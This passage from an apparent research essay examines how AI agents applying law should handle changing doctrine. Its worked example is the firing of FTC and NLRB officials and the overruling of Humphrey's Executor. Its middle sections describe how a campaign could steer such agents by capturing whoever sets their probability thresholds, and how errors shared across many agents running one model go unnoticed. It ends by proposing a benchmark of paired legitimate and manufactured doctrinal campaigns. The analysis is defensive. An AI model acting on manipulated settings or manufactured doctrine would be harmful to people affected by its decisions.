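The president had also fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. According to the Congressional Research Service, a trial judge reinstated Wilcox, but the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement because the government was likely to show that the board exercised considerable executive power. The agent obeys the Supreme Court's order in Wilcox's case but does not change its answer about the FTC, because that order only predicted how one case would end. The federal appeals court in Washington later reasoned similarly, noting that William Humphrey himself had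 been an FTC commissioner.

On 17 July a judge orders Slaughter's reinstatement. On 22 September the Supreme Court suspends that order and agrees to consider overruling Humphrey's. The agent now stops paying her salary under step 1 but puts the money in a separate account, because the justices may still rule for her. If the president fired another FTC commissioner that week, the agent would keep paying that person, because the suspension covers only Slaughter.

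On 29 June 2026 the justices overrule Humphrey's. No court with authority has questioned their right to sit, and their holding on the FTC is clear, so the agent adopts the new doctrine at step 3 and returns the money to the Treasury. Cases about other offices are harder to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports that dozens of agencies have similar protections, whose legal basis is now weak, and that members of at least eight agencies had sued over their dismissals.

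| Official fired without cause | What the rulings settled | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| FTC commissioner | The dismissal is valid | Stops pay |
| Federal Reserve governor | Congress may protect the job, under *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day | Keeps paying |
| NLRB member | Nothing directly, but the reasoning favours the president | Refers the question and holds the pay |
| Tax Court judge | The Court left the question open | Keeps paying under the statute |
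| Official whom an agency head appointed | The Court did not address it, and older decisions allow some protection | Keeps paying |

For the NLRB, the agent might estimate the probability at 0.8 and refer the question because that is below the raised threshold of 0.9. The dissenting justices predicted that these unresolved questions would cause "chaos" for agencies and lower courts. A designer should therefore expect many referrals after a landmark ruling as well as before it.

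The procedure also gives the right answers on both days in Brown and Barbara. For the Polish ministry, it refers the question on 17 December 2025, because the Tribunal's status is still pending before the Court of Justice, and follows EU law from the next day. These results are weak evidence that the procedure works, because it is easy to write a procedure that fits eight known answers.

### A campaign that outlasts the lag

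The Supreme Court began to doubt Humphrey's in the 1980s and weakened it in a series of cases from 2010 to 2024. A five-year lag would hardly have slowed this campaign and would eventually have helped it, because each decision that narrowed the precedent would have entered the AI's record of settled law five years later. By 2026 the record would have contained considerable support for abandoning Humphrey's. The majority defended its decision on similar grounds, writing that keeping Humphrey's would mean departing from almost every later case on the subject.

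The campaign against birthright citizenship could take the same course. The National Constitution Center counts only five justices for the constitutional holding in Barbara, so a single changed vote could endanger it. Just Security argues that this overstates the risk, because the dissents suggest the justices were at least 7–2, and perhaps 8–1, against the order's central provision, which covered children of mothers in the country unlawfully. Either way, members of Congress had introduced at least three bills to similar effect by mid-July. If such a campaign has a 3% chance of success each year, it has about a 14% chance over five years and 60% over thirty.

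If an independent court eventually adopts the doctrine after open argument, the procedure has to accept it, and Hart would say it should. A campaign is not illegitimate just because it is patient, since the NAACP worked on its school cases for about two decades. A longer lag would delay legitimate and illegitimate campaigns equally.

### Capture of whoever chooses the settings

The procedure depends on a reference date, a list of courts, a starting probability, correlations, cost tables and a panel of reviewers. Somebody has to choose all of these, and a campaign that controls those choices can succeed without winning any argument about doctrine.

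In the example with five rulings for a doctrine and one against, the probability was 0.64 and the threshold was 0.9. Suppose a captured standards body raises the starting probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the multiplier applied to the harm of wrongful adoption while courts disagree from nine to four. The same rulings now give a probability of 0.83, and the threshold falls to 0.8, so the AI adopts the doctrine. Both changes look like technical adjustments, and an expert could defend either one.

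Dividing the settings among several bodies helps only if a campaign has to capture more than one. If each of three bodies has a 10% chance of being captured and any one of them can change the outcome alone, a campaign has a 27% chance of gaining control of the outcome. That chance falls to 2.8% if two of the three must agree to every change. These figures assume that the captures are independent, which is unlikely if one government appoints all three bodies. A delay of perhaps two years before new settings take effect would give critics time to test them on old cases.

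### One error in many systems

Suppose 1,000 officials each have a 5% chance of misreading a new ruling. If they read it separately, about 50 will get it wrong, and the people affected will notice that other offices do things differently. If 1,000 AI agents share a model and its settings, there is a 95% chance that none gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is the same, but when the AI agents are wrong, the error is nationwide and people have no correct office to compare theirs with.

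The procedure's safeguards work badly against a shared error. Agents that make the same error don't produce the disagreement that triggers a referral, and if judges rely on the same model, their rulings may not reveal the error either. Buying models from several developers gives only limited protection, because those models can share a bias. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, for example, reports a preference for newer statutes in models from different developers.

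When agents share an error, one correction fixes it everywhere, but somebody has to find it first. Giving agents different settings would make errors easier to find, but people in the same position would get different treatment. A better option is to run a second model with different settings in the background. It would answer the same questions without acting on its answers, and a reviewer would examine any disagreement with the main model.

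### Existing benchmarks that could support a test

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI can tell a legitimate change in doctrine from a manufactured one. Kolt and colleagues observe that most evaluations measure how well AI performs legal tasks, and few measure whether it obeys the law while doing other work. Several recent benchmarks supply some of what a test for manufactured doctrine would need.

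| Benchmark | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* | 236 real Supreme Court overrulings, in a public dataset | Gradual narrowing and failed campaigns |
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Grading against the law in force on a given date | Contested changes in case law |
| Jung and colleagues | Questions about why courts changed their answers | Controversial changes |
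| *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* | Separate scores for older and newer law | Changes in case law |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Documents altered in measured doses | Campaigns that develop over time |

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) contains 1,670 test items built from the decisions of three Thai courts. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without close family or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her lump sum from the social security fund. The law then excluded siblings, but a 2015 amendment let them inherit. The same model decided against the sister when given the old text and for her when given the new one.

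Thirteen open-weight models scored 0.25 points lower out of ten when they read the current text of an amended section instead of the text in force at the time. Scores fell by 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, and did not fall where it had changed only the wording. Checking which sections the models cited missed almost all of the problem, because an amended section usually keeps its number. A test of doctrinal change should therefore grade the legal conclusion and its reasons, and include wording changes that don't alter the rule.

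Akarajaradwong and colleagues also audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and concluded that none grades a model on which version of the law it uses. This seems too strong, since *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, which is on their list, accepts an answer only if it names the correct version. But only ten of the 53 date every item, so most could not support such a test.

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) comes closer to testing changes in doctrine. Models are given a Korean judgment and a later legal change, often a reversal of precedent, and must say when a court could have reached a similar result. On a low reasoning setting, GPT-5 was right 43% of the time when the old rule governed and 75% when the new one did. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% and 82%. In another task, models must identify what caused a shift in the courts' answers. When the cause was a reversal of precedent,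 GPT-5 identified it 54% of the time and Gemini 45%. Newer models probably do better, but Jung and colleagues deliberately left out controversial changes, which are the ones campaigns try to bring about.

### Simulated campaigns

The 236 American overrulings are the best starting point for a new test. Researchers could move each one to an invented country with new names and facts, so that memorized outcomes would not help models. They would then turn each overruling into a dated record of rulings, briefs, articles and statutes covering 30 simulated years, and pair it with a manufactured counterpart.

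The twins in each pair would contain the same doctrine and the same number of documents, and differ only in how the doctrine changed. In one pair, five judges reach the same conclusion separately in the legitimate version and copy it from a single brief in the manufactured one. In another, the judges who change the doctrine hold their seats lawfully in the legitimate version and occupy seats that belong to others in the manufactured one. A third kind of manufactured record would rely on a misquoted or forged ruling. Half the pairs would have an organised campaign in both versions and half in neither, so an AI could not score well by treating coordination as proof that a change was manufactured.

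The AI would receive the documents in order and carry out a task every three simulated months, such as drafting a dismissal letter. A direct question about whether a precedent still stands would warn it what to look for. The test would measure:

- **Wrongful adoption:** the share of manufactured changes that the AI acts on.
- **Wrongful refusal:** the share of legitimate changes that it never acts on.
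- **Delay:** the median time between a legitimate change and the AI's first correct use of it.
- **Referrals:** the share of records in which it passes the question to a human.

Reporting all four would expose systems that do well on one by doing badly on another. The table shows three such systems and an invented useful one. It assumes that half the proposed changes are legitimate and that reviewers always answer correctly. The penalty is 3 for a wrongful adoption, 1 for a wrongful refusal and 0.4 for a referral.

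| System | Wrongful adoption | Wrongful refusal | Delay | Referrals | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the old doctrine | 0% | 100% | Never adopts | 0% | 0.50 |
| Adopts every change | 100% | 0% | None | 0% | 1.50 |
| Refers every change | 0% | 0% | Length of the review | 100% | 0.40 |
| Invented useful system | 5% | 15% | 3 months | 20% | 0.23 |

With 236 manufactured records, a measured wrongful adoption rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good system from a poor one, but not to rank several good ones.

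The same records could test for failures that remain when the four rules are combined. Some campaigns would last one year and others 25, to show whether a lag stops slow campaigns as well as fast ones. In some records, someone would change the reference date or a court's rating halfway through. To measure shared errors, researchers would run several models on every record. If two models each fail on 10% of the records and their errors are independent, both should fail on about 1%. If both fail on 6%, the correlation between their errors is about 0.56, and the second model is a poor check on the first.

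Cases on which theories of law disagree, such as Brown just before it was decided, need a separate test set in which no case has a single correct answer. Researchers could report how often an AI's answers match each theory. This would at least show which theory its designers had built in.

Molfetta and colleagues used different models to write their questions and to answer them, and this test should do the same, with lawyers checking a sample of the twins. Invented law cannot show what a model absorbs from a real campaign during training. To find out, researchers would have to train an open model on a campaign's documents, as Slocum and colleagues did with false claims about baking. Part of the test would also have to stay private, as 500 of the Thai cases do, because a published collection of manufactured campaigns would show campaigners which methods work.
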